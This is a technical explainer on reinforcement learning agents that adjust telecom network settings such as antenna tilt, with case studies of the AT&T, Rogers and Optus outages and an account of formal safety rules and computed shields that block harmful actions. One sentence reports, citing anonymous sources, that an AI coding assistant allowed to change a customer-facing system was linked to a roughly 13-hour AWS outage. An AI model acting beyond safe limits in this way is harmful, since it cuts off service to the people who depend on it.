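# Reinforcement learning agents in communications networks: the rules that block harmful actions and the assurance needed before deployment

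## What learning agents control in a network

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method of training a decision-making program by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many repetitions learns to favour the actions that score well. Researchers and equipment makers apply RL to communications networks because many network settings need adjusting as people move and traffic rises and falls. These include the angle of an antenna, the share of radio capacity that one group of customers gets, and the rate at which a video call sends data. Some settings also determine whether a phone has service, so an agent that chooses badly can leave people unable to call the emergency services. Much research therefore aims to stop bad choices before they reach the network.

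### From the phone to the Internet

Chapter 3 of the textbook *5G Mobile Networks* divides a cellular network into two parts. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations that exchange radio signals with phones. The mobile core, which typically serves a metropolitan area, authenticates subscribers, tracks which base station each one is using, records usage for billing and passes traffic to and from the Internet. A transport network, usually wired, joins the two. When someone opens a web page on a phone, the request goes by radio to a base station, through the transport network to the core, and out to the Internet. The reply comes back the same way, and the base station cuts it into pieces and schedules them over the available radio spectrum. If the phone is moving, one base station hands the connection to the next. A base station usually has several antennas facing different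 ways, and a cell is the area that one antenna sector serves on one frequency.

Software can change settings all along this path. It can alter an antenna's tilt (the downward angle of its beam) and transmit power at the mast. Handover thresholds set how much better a neighbouring cell's signal must be before a phone switches to it, and operators adjust them to move phones out of crowded cells. Software can also put a cell to sleep in quiet hours to save electricity while its neighbours carry the remaining traffic. An operator can divide the network into slices, each a share reserved for one type of service with its own performance targets. These targets might be short delays for factory robots and a high data rate for home broadband, and the split between slices can change with demand. Software also chooses the routes that traffic takes through the transport network, further in, and sets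 sending rates at the ends of the path. Sending too fast makes queues build up, while sending too slowly wastes capacity.

These settings interact. A single video-calling service may need changes to antenna tilt, bit rate and its treatment in the core network, according to *Bringing reinforcement learning solutions to action in telecom networks*, a 2022 article from the equipment maker Ericsson. Operators judge the outcome by key performance indicators (KPIs), which summarise raw measurements as quantities such as coverage, delay or the share of handovers that succeed.

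### Antenna tilt as a decision problem

Tilt is a convenient example because it is one number with a plain effect on the ground. In the simulated city used for the experiments in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020), antennas are 32 metres high and can tilt from 1 to 16 degrees. On flat ground, the centre of the beam would land about 1.8 kilometres away at 1 degree, about 900 metres at 2 degrees and little more than 110 metres at 16 degrees.

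More downtilt therefore concentrates the signal on a smaller area. Phones there receive a stronger signal, the cell can serve more of them, and less of the signal interferes with neighbouring cells. Phones farther out receive a weaker signal, and beyond some distance it is too weak for them to connect. If no neighbouring cell covers that area, it becomes a coverage hole, where phones have no service.

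To hand this problem to an agent, engineers write it as a Markov decision process (MDP). Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of the field, define an MDP by four components, $(S, A, P, r)$. For tilt they look like this:

- $S$ is the set of states. Aumayr and colleagues describe a cell by four numbers between 0 and 1: its current downtilt and its KPIs for coverage, capacity and quality, where quality stands for interference between cells. They record the KPIs as risks, so a high coverage figure is bad news.
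- $A$ is the set of actions: tilt one step up, hold, or tilt one step down.
- $P$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, split it in two. The next tilt is simply the old tilt plus the step. The KPIs respond with some randomness, and the agent does not know the probabilities in advance.
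- $r$ is the reward. Aumayr and colleagues use $r = -\log(1 + \mathrm{COV}^2 + \mathrm{CAP}^2 + \mathrm{QUAL}^2)$. The best possible score is zero, and the squares make one large risk cost more than several small ones.

A policy, $\pi$, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

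The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future rewards. At 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of an immediate one. Aumayr and colleagues set it to 0, so their agent learned only which step would give the best KPIs at the next measurement. This turns the problem into a contextual bandit, which is how *Learning Optimal Antenna Tilt Control Policies* (2022) formulates tilt control from the outset. Ignoring future rewards simplifies training, but it also means the agent doesn't learn to avoid a step that looks good now and causes trouble later.

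Some invented numbers show how the reward behaves. Suppose a cell's beam reaches too far into its neighbours, giving risks of 0.2 for coverage, 0.3 for capacity and 0.5 for quality. The reward is $-\log(1.38)$, or about −0.32. One step of downtilt changes coverage to 0.3 and quality to 0.3, and the reward improves to −0.24. A second step changes them to 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward improves again, slightly, to −0.23. An agent would learn to take both steps although the coverage risk has doubled. Nothing in the formula marks a level of coverage risk that is too high, and a fall in interference can always pay for a loss of coverage. An engineer who thinks some losses unacceptable has to add that separately, for instance as a rule that software can check. (The invented capacity figure stays fixed for a reason: in the experiments of Aumayr and colleagues, tilt had no effect on capacity.)

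The agent finds its policy through a loop. It observes the state, takes an action, and receives the next state and a reward. In Q-learning, the basis of several agents in these studies, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it adjusts that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

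The bracketed term is the reward plus the best return the agent expects from the new state $s'$, minus its old estimate. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far this difference moves the estimate. Four continuous numbers have too many combinations for a table, so a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), computes the estimates. Their accuracy depends on the agent's experience, and an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one. The agent therefore sometimes explores by trying actions whose effects are still uncertain.

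A real network only partly fits the MDP model, which assumes that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next. A cell's interference also depends on its neighbours' tilts, which the four-number state leaves out, and in the 2020 simulations one policy acted on each of 21 cells separately. Real measurements also arrive late and aggregated. Lu and colleagues conclude that, in practice, an agent controlling base stations can observe only part of the state.

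### Where the agents run

An agent needs a computer to run on and a way to reach the base station. In older networks, the equipment supplier's software usually controlled both. The operator set performance targets, and the supplier's algorithm decided how to meet them. In 2018 five mobile operators formed the O-RAN Alliance to change this (I, Xu and colleagues, *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*, 2026). Its design, called Open RAN or O-RAN, has standard interfaces that let third-party applications read measurements from base stations and request changes. Two controllers host these applications, one for slower decisions and one for faster ones. Lu and colleagues match applications to tasks and time scales roughly as follows.

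| Application | Where it runs | Control loop | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time controller, within the operator's management system | Over 1 second | Resource planning, slice targets, guidance for xApps |
| xApp | Near-real-time controller, at the network edge or in a regional cloud | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Handovers, division of radio resources, steering traffic between cells |
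| dApp | Inside the base station's own processing units | Under 10 milliseconds | Scheduling transmissions, steering beams |

O-RAN specifications do not yet include dApps as a standard tier, and the base station's own software still makes the fastest scheduling decisions.

I and colleagues give an energy-saving example that shows how the two established kinds of application work together. An operator wants to switch off part of a large antenna array when traffic is light. An rApp uses a trained model to work out how much of the array the operator can switch off while still meeting service targets, and the slower controller passes that limit to the faster one. An xApp then uses current measurements to pick a configuration within the limit and requests the change. The operator receives measurements of energy and service quality and decides whether the model needs updating.

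Either loop could control antenna tilt. I and colleagues assign xApps the main role in balancing coverage and capacity, with rApps in support, while Ericsson places tilt under the slower management system. Learning is slow in either loop. In *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026), the base station changes tilt only once every several time slots, so each training example from the physical network takes that long to collect. The agent also trains on data from a digital twin, a simulator of the particular network.

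### Why operators want learning, and what exploration costs

Many existing tilt controllers follow rules written by experts, such as "if the coverage risk is high, tilt up". These rules are easy to read and behave predictably. Aumayr and colleagues argue that they do not scale or adapt well enough for modern networks. Lu and colleagues write that fixed rules still work under well-defined conditions, but become hard to design and maintain when traffic, goals and constraints keep changing.

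One argument for learning agents is the size of the problem. With 16 whole-degree settings for each of 21 cells, there are about $2 \times 10^{25}$ combinations, and the best setting for one cell depends on its neighbours. Ericsson's engineers also say they lack models of people's movements, their demand for data and the way signals travel through a city that are accurate enough to calculate the answer directly. Conditions can also change abruptly. *Resilience Optimization in 6G and Beyond Integrated Satellite-Terrestrial Networks* (2026) uses an agent to adjust the tilt and power of neighbouring base stations after others fail, a case that rules tuned for an intact network may handle poorly. There is also some commercial evidence. Ericsson reported in 2022 that RL-based products, trained in simulators and emulators before going live, had raised download throughput by 12 percent in one operator's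 network and cut transmission power by 20 percent in another's.

Training an agent to perform that well is risky on a live network, because the agent learns partly by taking random actions. RL's first successes came mainly in games, where the environment was readily available and training was inexpensive. Losing a game harms nobody, and the next game starts afresh. The simulator used by Aumayr and colleagues could also start afresh, and it reset every cell to a random tilt at the end of each episode. No operator would do this to a city's live network. Tilting a live cell's antenna one step too far down can drop the call of somebody at the cell's edge, and tilting it back up a few minutes later does not restore the call. If an agent took a random action one time in ten, about two cells in a network of 21 would be acting at random at every step.

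In the simulation, an unrestricted DQN agent began with a much lower reward than the existing type of controller, and the gap was larger for coverage than for interference. In 2020, Vannella and colleagues called exploration the main source of danger in RL and wrote that the risk of degraded service had kept RL tilt control out of real networks. Ericsson's *Accelerating reinforcement learning for intent-based RAN optimization* still said in 2024 that poor performance early in training was usually unacceptable on a live network, and warned that learning there could cause outages. Lu and colleagues have since given similarly cautious advice, recommending training first on records of past operation and then, if at all, fine-tuning on the live network under constraints or close monitoring.

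### Agents built on language models

The word "agent" now has a second meaning in networking. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) distinguishes models trained for one optimisation task from agents, many built on large language models, that plan and use external tools. A language-model agent might read an engineer's request in ordinary English, check the network's state, try a change in a simulator and then call the interface that alters the configuration.

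This difference matters for safety because the tilt agent has only three possible outputs, and a tester can check what it does in any chosen state. A language model that writes configurations can produce one that nobody listed beforehand and that is correctly formatted but wrong for the network. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) argues that language models should still take over the coordinating role from narrow models, including RL agents, and treats slow responses and invented facts as problems for further research.

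There is little evidence so far about speed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 139 groups of papers on systems that interpret requests or goals for a network, many of them using language models. Fifty of the groups contained a claim that the system fitted a control loop or time budget, but only four of these supported it with matching measurements. Queues are one reason such claims can fail. In one of the reviewers' own tests, every decision met a 10-second budget when requests arrived one at a time, but none did once about five requests arrived per second.

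*Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning* (2026) proposes using a language model to interpret what the operator wants, and separate components to evaluate the numerical policy, check constraints and carry out the change. For example, an operator might type that a stadium needs good coverage tonight. The language model would turn that request into targets, and an RL agent would still choose the tilt steps. The constraint check can stop a harmful step whether the language model's targets or the RL agent's policy caused it.

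## Harmful actions and the rules that describe them

Operators change network settings every night, usually without customers noticing, but occasionally one change disables a network that serves millions of people. Three such outages have detailed public accounts. The US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), published *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) is a consultants' report for the Canadian regulator. Kerry Schott led an independent review of the Optus outage in Australia. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a critical commentary, summarises and quotes that review, and Michael West Media's *'Mistakes, gaps' during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) adds the number of failed calls.

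| | AT&T, February 2024 | Rogers, July 2022 | Optus, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | An employee added a misconfigured network element | Staff deleted a filter on routing information | An engineer isolated a firewall without diverting its traffic |
| Missing check | Peer review and adequate testing | Laboratory test, higher approval, overload limit on core routers | A traffic-diversion step, and regional monitoring of emergency calls |
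| Duration | At least 12 hours | About 26 hours | Almost 14 hours |
| Users affected | More than 125 million devices | More than 12 million customers | Emergency callers in three states and territories and part of a fourth |
| Emergency calls | More than 25,000 failed | 911 calling stopped | 455 of 605 failed |
| Account | FCC | Xona Partners | Surfing Complexity, Michael West Media |

### How one change disabled each network

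AT&T's new network element went live at 2:42 in the morning, during routine maintenance. Its errors passed to downstream equipment, which had no control to contain them. Within three minutes, the network had entered "protect mode", an automatic response meant to stop a fault from spreading, and disconnected every device. Engineers undid the change in about two hours, but then every phone tried to register at once and overwhelmed the registration systems. Some 911 calls were still failing that afternoon. One employee had written the faulty configuration and another had loaded it, and the loading step did not include a check that a colleague had reviewed it.

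The change at Rogers was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. While tidying the configuration of the distribution routers, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers. The core routers had no overload limit of their own and crashed within minutes. Rogers had first rated the whole upgrade high risk. After the early phases went well, a risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating to low, and staff no longer had to test the change in a laboratory or seek higher approval. But staff had not deleted this filter in the early phases, so the success of those phases was poor evidence about the sixth. An agent's record of safe operation has the same weakness, since it covers only the actions the agent has tried in the conditions it has met.

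Optus's contractor, Nokia, had upgraded fifteen of eighteen firewalls without trouble. Before the sixteenth upgrade, a network engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution. The procedure Nokia had chosen dated from 2022 and did not divert traffic first. Ordinary calls were rerouted automatically, but emergency calls were not. Two deaths were related to calls that failed to connect, and Optus and Nokia did not know of the problem for about 13 hours, Michael West Media reported.

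Schott's review attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and of "disciplined adherence to procedure". Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer correctly carried out a procedure that three reviewers had approved. A software rule that checked each step against the approved procedure would therefore have allowed the upgrade, whereas a rule that checked whether emergency calls still had a route would have stopped it.

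None of these accounts mentions a learning agent. People made all three changes, although conventional automation contributed. AT&T's protect mode turned a fault into a nationwide outage, and Rogers's algorithm removed the scrutiny that might have caught the error. The faults were also in parts of the network that a tilt agent cannot change. They more closely resemble faults that an agent could cause by choosing routes or rewriting configurations.

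Reports of large outages in 2026 do not attribute them to a learning agent either. Verizon's network failed for at least ten hours on 14 January, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by 'Software Issue'* (2026) reported the company's explanation, which is too vague to rule much out. Telstra's outage in Australia in July came from faulty software on a server that keeps network time. The operator had ignored a supplier's warning, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… Telstra, Verizon, AT&T*. Telstra told a Senate inquiry that 604 emergency calls had encountered an error, according to *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party. When Microsoft's online services failed for almost 24 hours,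 the company said that the cause was a network upgrade and had nothing to do with AI or agents, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*.

The closest case comes from cloud computing. Amazon Web Services had an outage of roughly 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers reportedly allowed Kiro, an AI coding assistant, to change a system that customers used. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) attributes this to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Kiro is a different kind of program from an RL controller. Without a count of how many learning agents control live networks, and how much authority they have, the lack of a telecoms case is weak evidence that such agents are safe.

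### How harms differ

A domain rule is a machine-checkable statement of what engineers, standards or regulators forbid or require. An action is harmful if it breaks a domain rule or makes a later breach unavoidable. The second kind of action looks harmless when the agent takes it. Suppose a sleeping cell needs five minutes to wake and a crowd will leave a stadium in three. Putting the cell to sleep breaks no rule at that moment, but no later action can restore capacity in time.

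Harm can also stay hidden for much longer. Optus had cut an emergency-call timer from 600 seconds to 10 to speed up retries, after its regulator raised concerns about a phone model that could not reconnect after a failed emergency call. Schott's review identified the shorter timer as the only significant difference between how Optus and other Australian networks handled emergency calls, and Optus has since restored the 600 seconds. An agent that made such a change would have received no penalty for it until a firewall went offline. With a discount factor of 0, like that of the tilt agent described earlier, it would never have attributed that penalty to the timer change.

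Undoing an action may not undo its effects. AT&T removed the faulty element in two hours, but by then millions of phones had been disconnected and were trying to reconnect, and recovery took most of the day. A missed emergency call cannot be undone. Harms also differ in how far they spread. One badly tilted antenna affects its own cell and the neighbouring ones, whereas a routing error can spread through equipment that serves a whole country.

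The worst case for any scheme that relies on rollback is an action that cuts off the operator's own access. Rogers's management network, which engineers use to reach and repair equipment, ran over the same core that had crashed. Staff could not log in remotely and at first could not see the routers' error logs. Their phones and Internet connections had failed too, so Rogers sent SIM cards from competing operators to its remote sites. Finding the cause took about 14 hours. Rogers had also made several changes that night, and engineers could not tell which to reverse. An agent that makes a change every few seconds would leave engineers with far more changes to check.

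These differences affect how much protection an action needs. Engineers may let an agent try an action whose effects are local and reversible, then correct it afterwards. If the effects could spread, or the action could cut off the engineers' access to the network, they have to block it before it reaches the network.

### What a rule can look like

The simplest rule is a bound on a setting. If $x_t$ is the value of a setting at step $t$, the rule is

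$$x_{\min} \le x_t \le x_{\max}.$$

A tilt range of 1 to 16 degrees and a maximum transmit power are both bounds, which software can check by reading one number. But a bound's usefulness depends on the reasoning used to set it. Optus accepted a timer value of 10 seconds, while other Australian carriers used values between 150 and 600 seconds.

A second form limits how fast a setting may change:

$$|x_{t+1} - x_t| \le \Delta.$$

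When $\Delta$ is one degree, a tilt agent cannot move an antenna from one end of its range to the other in a single step, but it can still do so gradually. At one step every 15 minutes, moving from 1 degree to 16 takes under four hours, so engineers may also limit total movement per day.

Other rules forbid a combination of settings that are acceptable separately. For a firewall $f$, the rule that Optus needed is

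$$\neg\,(\text{isolated}_f \wedge \neg\,\text{diverted}_f),$$

which reads "never isolated and undiverted at once". Leaving traffic undiverted had been safe in six earlier upgrades of the same type, because nobody had isolated the equipment. Isolating it would also have been safe if the traffic had gone elsewhere first. An energy-saving agent needs a similar rule against switching off two cells that back each other up. The difficulty is in knowing the pairs, since 1,000 cells have 499,500 of them and a dangerous combination may involve three cells or more.

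Some rules concern the state that an action produces. An engineer may not care which tilt the agent selects as long as the coverage risk stays below a limit $c$. Because the network's response is partly random, the rule has to allow for chance:

$$\Pr(\mathrm{COV}_{t+1} \le c \mid s_t, a_t) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

In the invented tilt example from earlier, the reward favoured two steps of downtilt, although they raised the coverage risk from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.4. With an accurate prediction, a limit of 0.35 would permit the first step and block the second. Twenty-one cells that each decide every 15 minutes make 2,016 decisions a day, so even a $\delta$ of one in a thousand would allow about two breaches a day. The rule also depends on a model that predicts the next state, so an error in the model can lead the rule to permit a harmful action or block a safe one.

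Conditions over time cover what must keep happening, or must happen soon after something else:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{neighbour fails} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 60\,\mathrm{s}}\ \text{cell awake}).$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}_{\le 60\,\mathrm{s}}$ means "within 60 seconds", so a sleeping cell must wake within a minute of its neighbour's failure. The notation is temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Regulators write rules of this kind in ordinary language. After the Optus outage, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) wrote that carriers must ensure that emergency calls reach the emergency service "at all times". To check such a rule, software needs a record of what has happened so far as well as the current settings.

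The last form gives an expected direction of response. When a sender loses more packets, the network is probably congested, and a congestion controller should not react by sending faster. If $\pi(\ell, z)$ is the sending rate that the policy picks at loss rate $\ell$, with all other observations $z$ unchanged, then

$$\ell' \ge \ell \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\ell', z) \le \pi(\ell, z).$$

This rule captures engineering knowledge without requiring anyone to specify the correct rate. It constrains the policy as a whole, because a single action is not enough to determine whether the agent would have acted differently at a higher loss. Checking the rule means comparing the policy's outputs across many inputs or proving the property mathematically. "All other observations unchanged" is a strong condition. On a radio link, interference can cause packet loss even when the path has spare capacity, and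 an engineer may then want a different rule.

### Where rules come from and who maintains them

Some limits come from technical standards. 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, defines which values equipment must understand. For example, a phone accepts a handover offset between −15 and +15 decibels. That range keeps messages valid but is little help in choosing an offset for a particular street. Similarly, O-RAN specifications define how one controller passes a limit to another, but the operator has to supply the limit.

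Radio licences restrict frequencies and power, and exposure rules protect people near antennas. These often need a calculation before an agent can use them. International guidelines set a limit of 10 watts per square metre for public exposure above 2 gigahertz, averaged over 30 minutes. In open space, an antenna with transmit power $P$ and gain $G$ (the factor by which it concentrates power in the beam) produces a power density at distance $d$ of

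$$q = \frac{PG}{4\pi d^2}.$$

If $PG$ is 10 kilowatts, $q$ falls to the limit about 9 metres in front of the antenna. Doubling the power extends this distance to about 13 metres, and tilting the antenna moves the zone where $q$ exceeds the limit up or down. An agent that controls both power and tilt therefore needs a joint rule that accounts for nearby balconies and roofs. Reflections from buildings complicate the calculation.

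Service contracts add promises about delay, data rate or availability for a network slice. Lu and colleagues list compliance with these contracts as a strict requirement on live radio networks, along with latency, safety, robustness, fairness and explainability.

Much of the rest comes from experience with past failures. After the AT&T outage, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) reminded companies of industry practices, most of them a decade old. They include keeping a documented plan for backing out of a change, testing upgrades in an environment that imitates the network and its load, and testing again after the change. Some of these translate directly into rules for an agent, such as "apply no action unless a saved configuration exists to return to". Peer review is harder to apply because an xApp makes decisions several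 times a second, too fast for people to review, so reviewers would have to examine the policy and its rules in advance.

The FCC also wrote that it "should not be possible" to load a change that has not met the operator's criteria. AT&T has since adopted procedures that prevent maintenance from starting until someone confirms the required review, which was previously only a written instruction. Engineers also want the rules that bind an agent to block harmful actions rather than only forbid them.

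Many organisations share responsibility for keeping rules current. Standards bodies issue new releases, regulators amend their requirements, sales teams sign contracts, and suppliers and operators maintain procedures and equipment records. In the Optus case, several records were out of date or wrong: the old procedure, a database that listed the firewall as low risk, and a change request with the risk label "no impact". If an agent's rules are based on records like these, they will contain the same errors. Each rule needs a named owner and a recorded reason, so that anyone who changes a timer to fix one problem can see what else depends on it.

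### Harms that are hard to write down

Australian law already required Optus to carry emergency calls, but Optus had no measurement that would have revealed the failure quickly. Its chief executive said the company's data had looked normal after the upgrade and that it did not specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Schott's review found that these calls were monitored using combined figures for the whole country. Telstra, which answers calls to Australia's emergency number, saw nothing unusual either. People tried to call from 605 phone numbers, and calls from 66 of them got through on another network. Telstra told the inquiry that a rise of 66 calls over 14 hours was not noticeable (iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*).

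Emergency calls are too rare for their loss to show up in an ordinary KPI. The 605 numbers work out at about 43 an hour across a vast area, and most single cells would have carried none that day. An agent could remove the only route for emergency calls without any change in its reward. Engineers can detect this with test calls or a rule that checks whether a route exists, but somebody first has to realise that emergency calls may take a different route from ordinary ones.

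Interactions with phones are even harder to write rules for, because the operator does not control how phones behave. A seemingly safe rule, such as keeping cells transmitting, can leave callers worse off than shutting a tower down. During the AT&T outage, phones in emergency-only mode could reach 911 through another company's network, but not through an AT&T tower, which still had a signal but could not complete the call. Whether a tower should keep transmitting therefore depends on the state of the core network, which an agent at the base station may not observe.

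Unfairness is also hard to capture in a simple formula. An agent can improve average coverage in a region while one village loses service, and a minimum coverage level for each cell will not prevent this if the village occupies a small part of a large cell. Engineers can set limits for smaller areas, but they then need measurements from those areas and must decide whose loss of service is unacceptable.

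### Prohibitions and performance targets

A hard prohibition applies to every action, and no gain elsewhere can compensate for breaking it. Mathematically, it restricts what the agent may choose before any comparison of rewards:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_t \in A_{\text{safe}}(s_t) \ \text{for every } t,$$

where $A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ is the set of actions that the rules allow in state $s_t$. A performance target can go into the reward instead, as a penalty $\lambda c_t$ for missing it by an amount $c_t$. The weight $\lambda$ works as a price. If a slice misses its delay target for a minute and the operator owes the customer a refund, trading that loss against energy savings may be reasonable.

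Access to emergency services belongs in the first group. In July 2026 the Australian regulator took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches, each with a maximum penalty of 250,000 Australian dollars (ACMA, 2026). If an engineer put that figure into the reward as a penalty, the agent would cut off emergency callers whenever the expected saving exceeded the expected fine. The regulator's chair said that providing access "is not optional", which rules out such a trade.

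Numbers in regulations are not always suitable as safety limits for an agent. US wireless companies must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes of telephone service, equivalent to 30,000 users for half an hour. An outage that may affect a 911 call centre can be reportable at a lower user count. These thresholds determine when a company must file a report, so an agent that treated them as safety limits could cut off 30,000 people for 29 minutes without breaking a rule.

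A prohibition must also be one the agent can obey. An agent can obey the rule "No action may remove the last working route for emergency calls", and software can check whether an action complies if the record of routes is correct. No agent could guarantee that every emergency call will connect, because storms cut cables and equipment fails.

Several prohibitions together may leave no permitted action. After a neighbouring cell fails, every available antenna tilt, including the current one, may violate a coverage limit, so engineers have to decide in advance which rule the agent may break. AT&T's protect mode shows the harm that ranking such rules badly can cause. It stopped a fault from spreading by cutting off every phone on the network, including those calling 911.

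## Shields computed from logical rules and a network model

Checking each new setting against a limit misses actions that break no limit at the time but make a later breach unavoidable, such as putting a cell to sleep just before a crowd leaves a stadium. Software can detect these actions if engineers give it the rule in a formal language and a model of how the network may respond. It computes which actions always leave a way to keep following the rule, and a shield between the agent and the network blocks or replaces all others. Aumayr and colleagues also use "shield" for a component that compares agents with trusted controllers, and *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for one that corrects single actions.

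In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues stress that a computed shield's guarantees hold only for the model it was computed from. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), the notation used earlier for the rule about waking a sleeping cell. Its formulas apply to a sequence of moments, called a trace. $\mathbf{G}$ again means "always". Without a deadline, $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", so $\mathbf{F}\,p$ requires $p$ to hold now or at some later moment. LTL also has the operators $\mathbf{X}$ ("next") and $\mathbf{U}$ ("until"). $\mathbf{X}\,p$ requires $p$ to hold at the next moment, and $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ requires $q$ to hold at some moment and $p$ to hold at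 every moment before it.

The firewall rule that Optus needed becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{isolated} \wedge \neg\,\text{diverted})$. The alternative $\neg\,\text{isolated}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{diverted}$, or "keep the firewall in service until its traffic goes elsewhere", also requires the diversion to happen at some point, so a firewall that nobody ever upgrades would break it. Operators can also be nested. $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{covHigh}$ means that coverage always becomes high again, however often it drops.

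The firewall rule is a safety property, so a finite record is enough to prove a breach. "Coverage will eventually be high" is a liveness property, which no finite record can disprove because coverage may still improve later. A shield can enforce a safety property by blocking actions. For a liveness property, blocking can only keep the agent out of states from which the goal is unreachable. To force progress, the shield would have to step in at some point, and Könighofer and colleagues note that the agent might have reached the goal by itself a little later. Adding a deadline, such as 60 seconds, turns the requirement into a safety property.

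### Finding the states with a way out

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to build a shield for an RL agent from a safety property written as a logical formula. Software first translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads the trace one step at a time and enters an error state when the trace breaks the rule. The automaton stores only what it needs to check the rule, so it counts steps for "wait three steps after each change" but needs no memory for a simple coverage limit.

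The software then combines the automaton with a model of the environment that lists what can follow each action. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it has to include everything that the real system might do. Let $W_0$ be the set of combined states in which no rule is broken. The software repeatedly removes states from which the agent cannot be sure of staying inside the set:

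$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{for some action } a, \text{ every successor of } s \text{ under } a \text{ is in } W_i \,\}.$$

The condition requires only "some action" because the agent chooses what to do, but it covers "every successor" because the environment may respond as badly as the model permits. When a round removes no states, the remaining set $W$ contains exactly the states from which the agent can always avoid a breach. The shield then allows an action only if all its successors are in $W$.

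In an invented example, a cell's coverage fails at a downtilt of 11° or more under low load, and at 9° or more under high load. At each step the agent can tilt the antenna up one degree, tilt it down one degree, or hold it, and the load may turn high before the next step. With tilts from 1° to 16° and two load levels, there are 32 states.

$W_0$ contains 18 states, with tilts of 1° to 10° under low load and 1° to 8° under high load. In the first round, the software examines 10° under low load. Tilting down to 11° breaks the rule under either load, and holding at 10° or tilting up to 9° breaks it if the load becomes high. No action is certain to avoid a breach, so the software removes this state. It keeps 9° under low load because tilting up leads to 8°, which is acceptable under either load. The second round removes nothing, so the safe set is 1° to 8° under either load and 9° under low load.

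| Tilt and load | Is the rule broken now? | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 7° or less, either load | No | Tilt up, hold, tilt down |
| 8°, either load | No | Tilt up, hold |
| 9°, low load | No | Tilt up |
| 10°, low load | No | None |
| 9° or more, high load | Yes | None |
| 11° or more, low load | Yes | None |

(At 1° the antenna cannot tilt up any further.)

At 10° under low load, a simple check of the tilt against the current limit would pass, but none of the agent's available moves rules out a breach. The agent also cannot stay at 9°. The shield never lets it move there from 8°, so this restriction matters only if the antenna is already at 9° when engineers switch the shield on.

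A fixed limit of 8° would have given almost the same result here, but that limit depends on how quickly the antenna can move. If the agent could move the antenna two degrees per step, 10° under low load would be safe, because the agent could return to 8° in time. According to Lu and colleagues, an agent's decision interval typically matches the O-RAN control loop that hosts it. Engineers who move an agent to a different loop would therefore need to recompute its shield.

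Shields are harder to calculate by hand when the rules involve time. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank whose inflow valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. An open valve may add two litres a second while nothing flows out, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The combined model had 602 states, and the software built the shield in less than a second. Similarly, if a network rule sets a minimum time between configuration changes, the shield must block any change that could cause a violation before the agent is allowed to make another.

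Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on grid mazes, a simulated car and an Atari submarine game. The shielded agents broke none of the specified rules, and in most of the tests they learned faster than unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

These results depended on correct models. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the construction counts this as a win for the agent, and the shield allows every action from then on. A shield for a live network would need to raise an alarm at that point and hand control to another system.

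### Blocking before or after the agent chooses

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it decides, which at 8° would be "tilt up, hold". It can also act after the decision, so that if the agent proposes tilting down, the shield sends "hold" to the antenna instead. Alshiekh and colleagues call the first design a preemptive shield and the second a post-posed shield.

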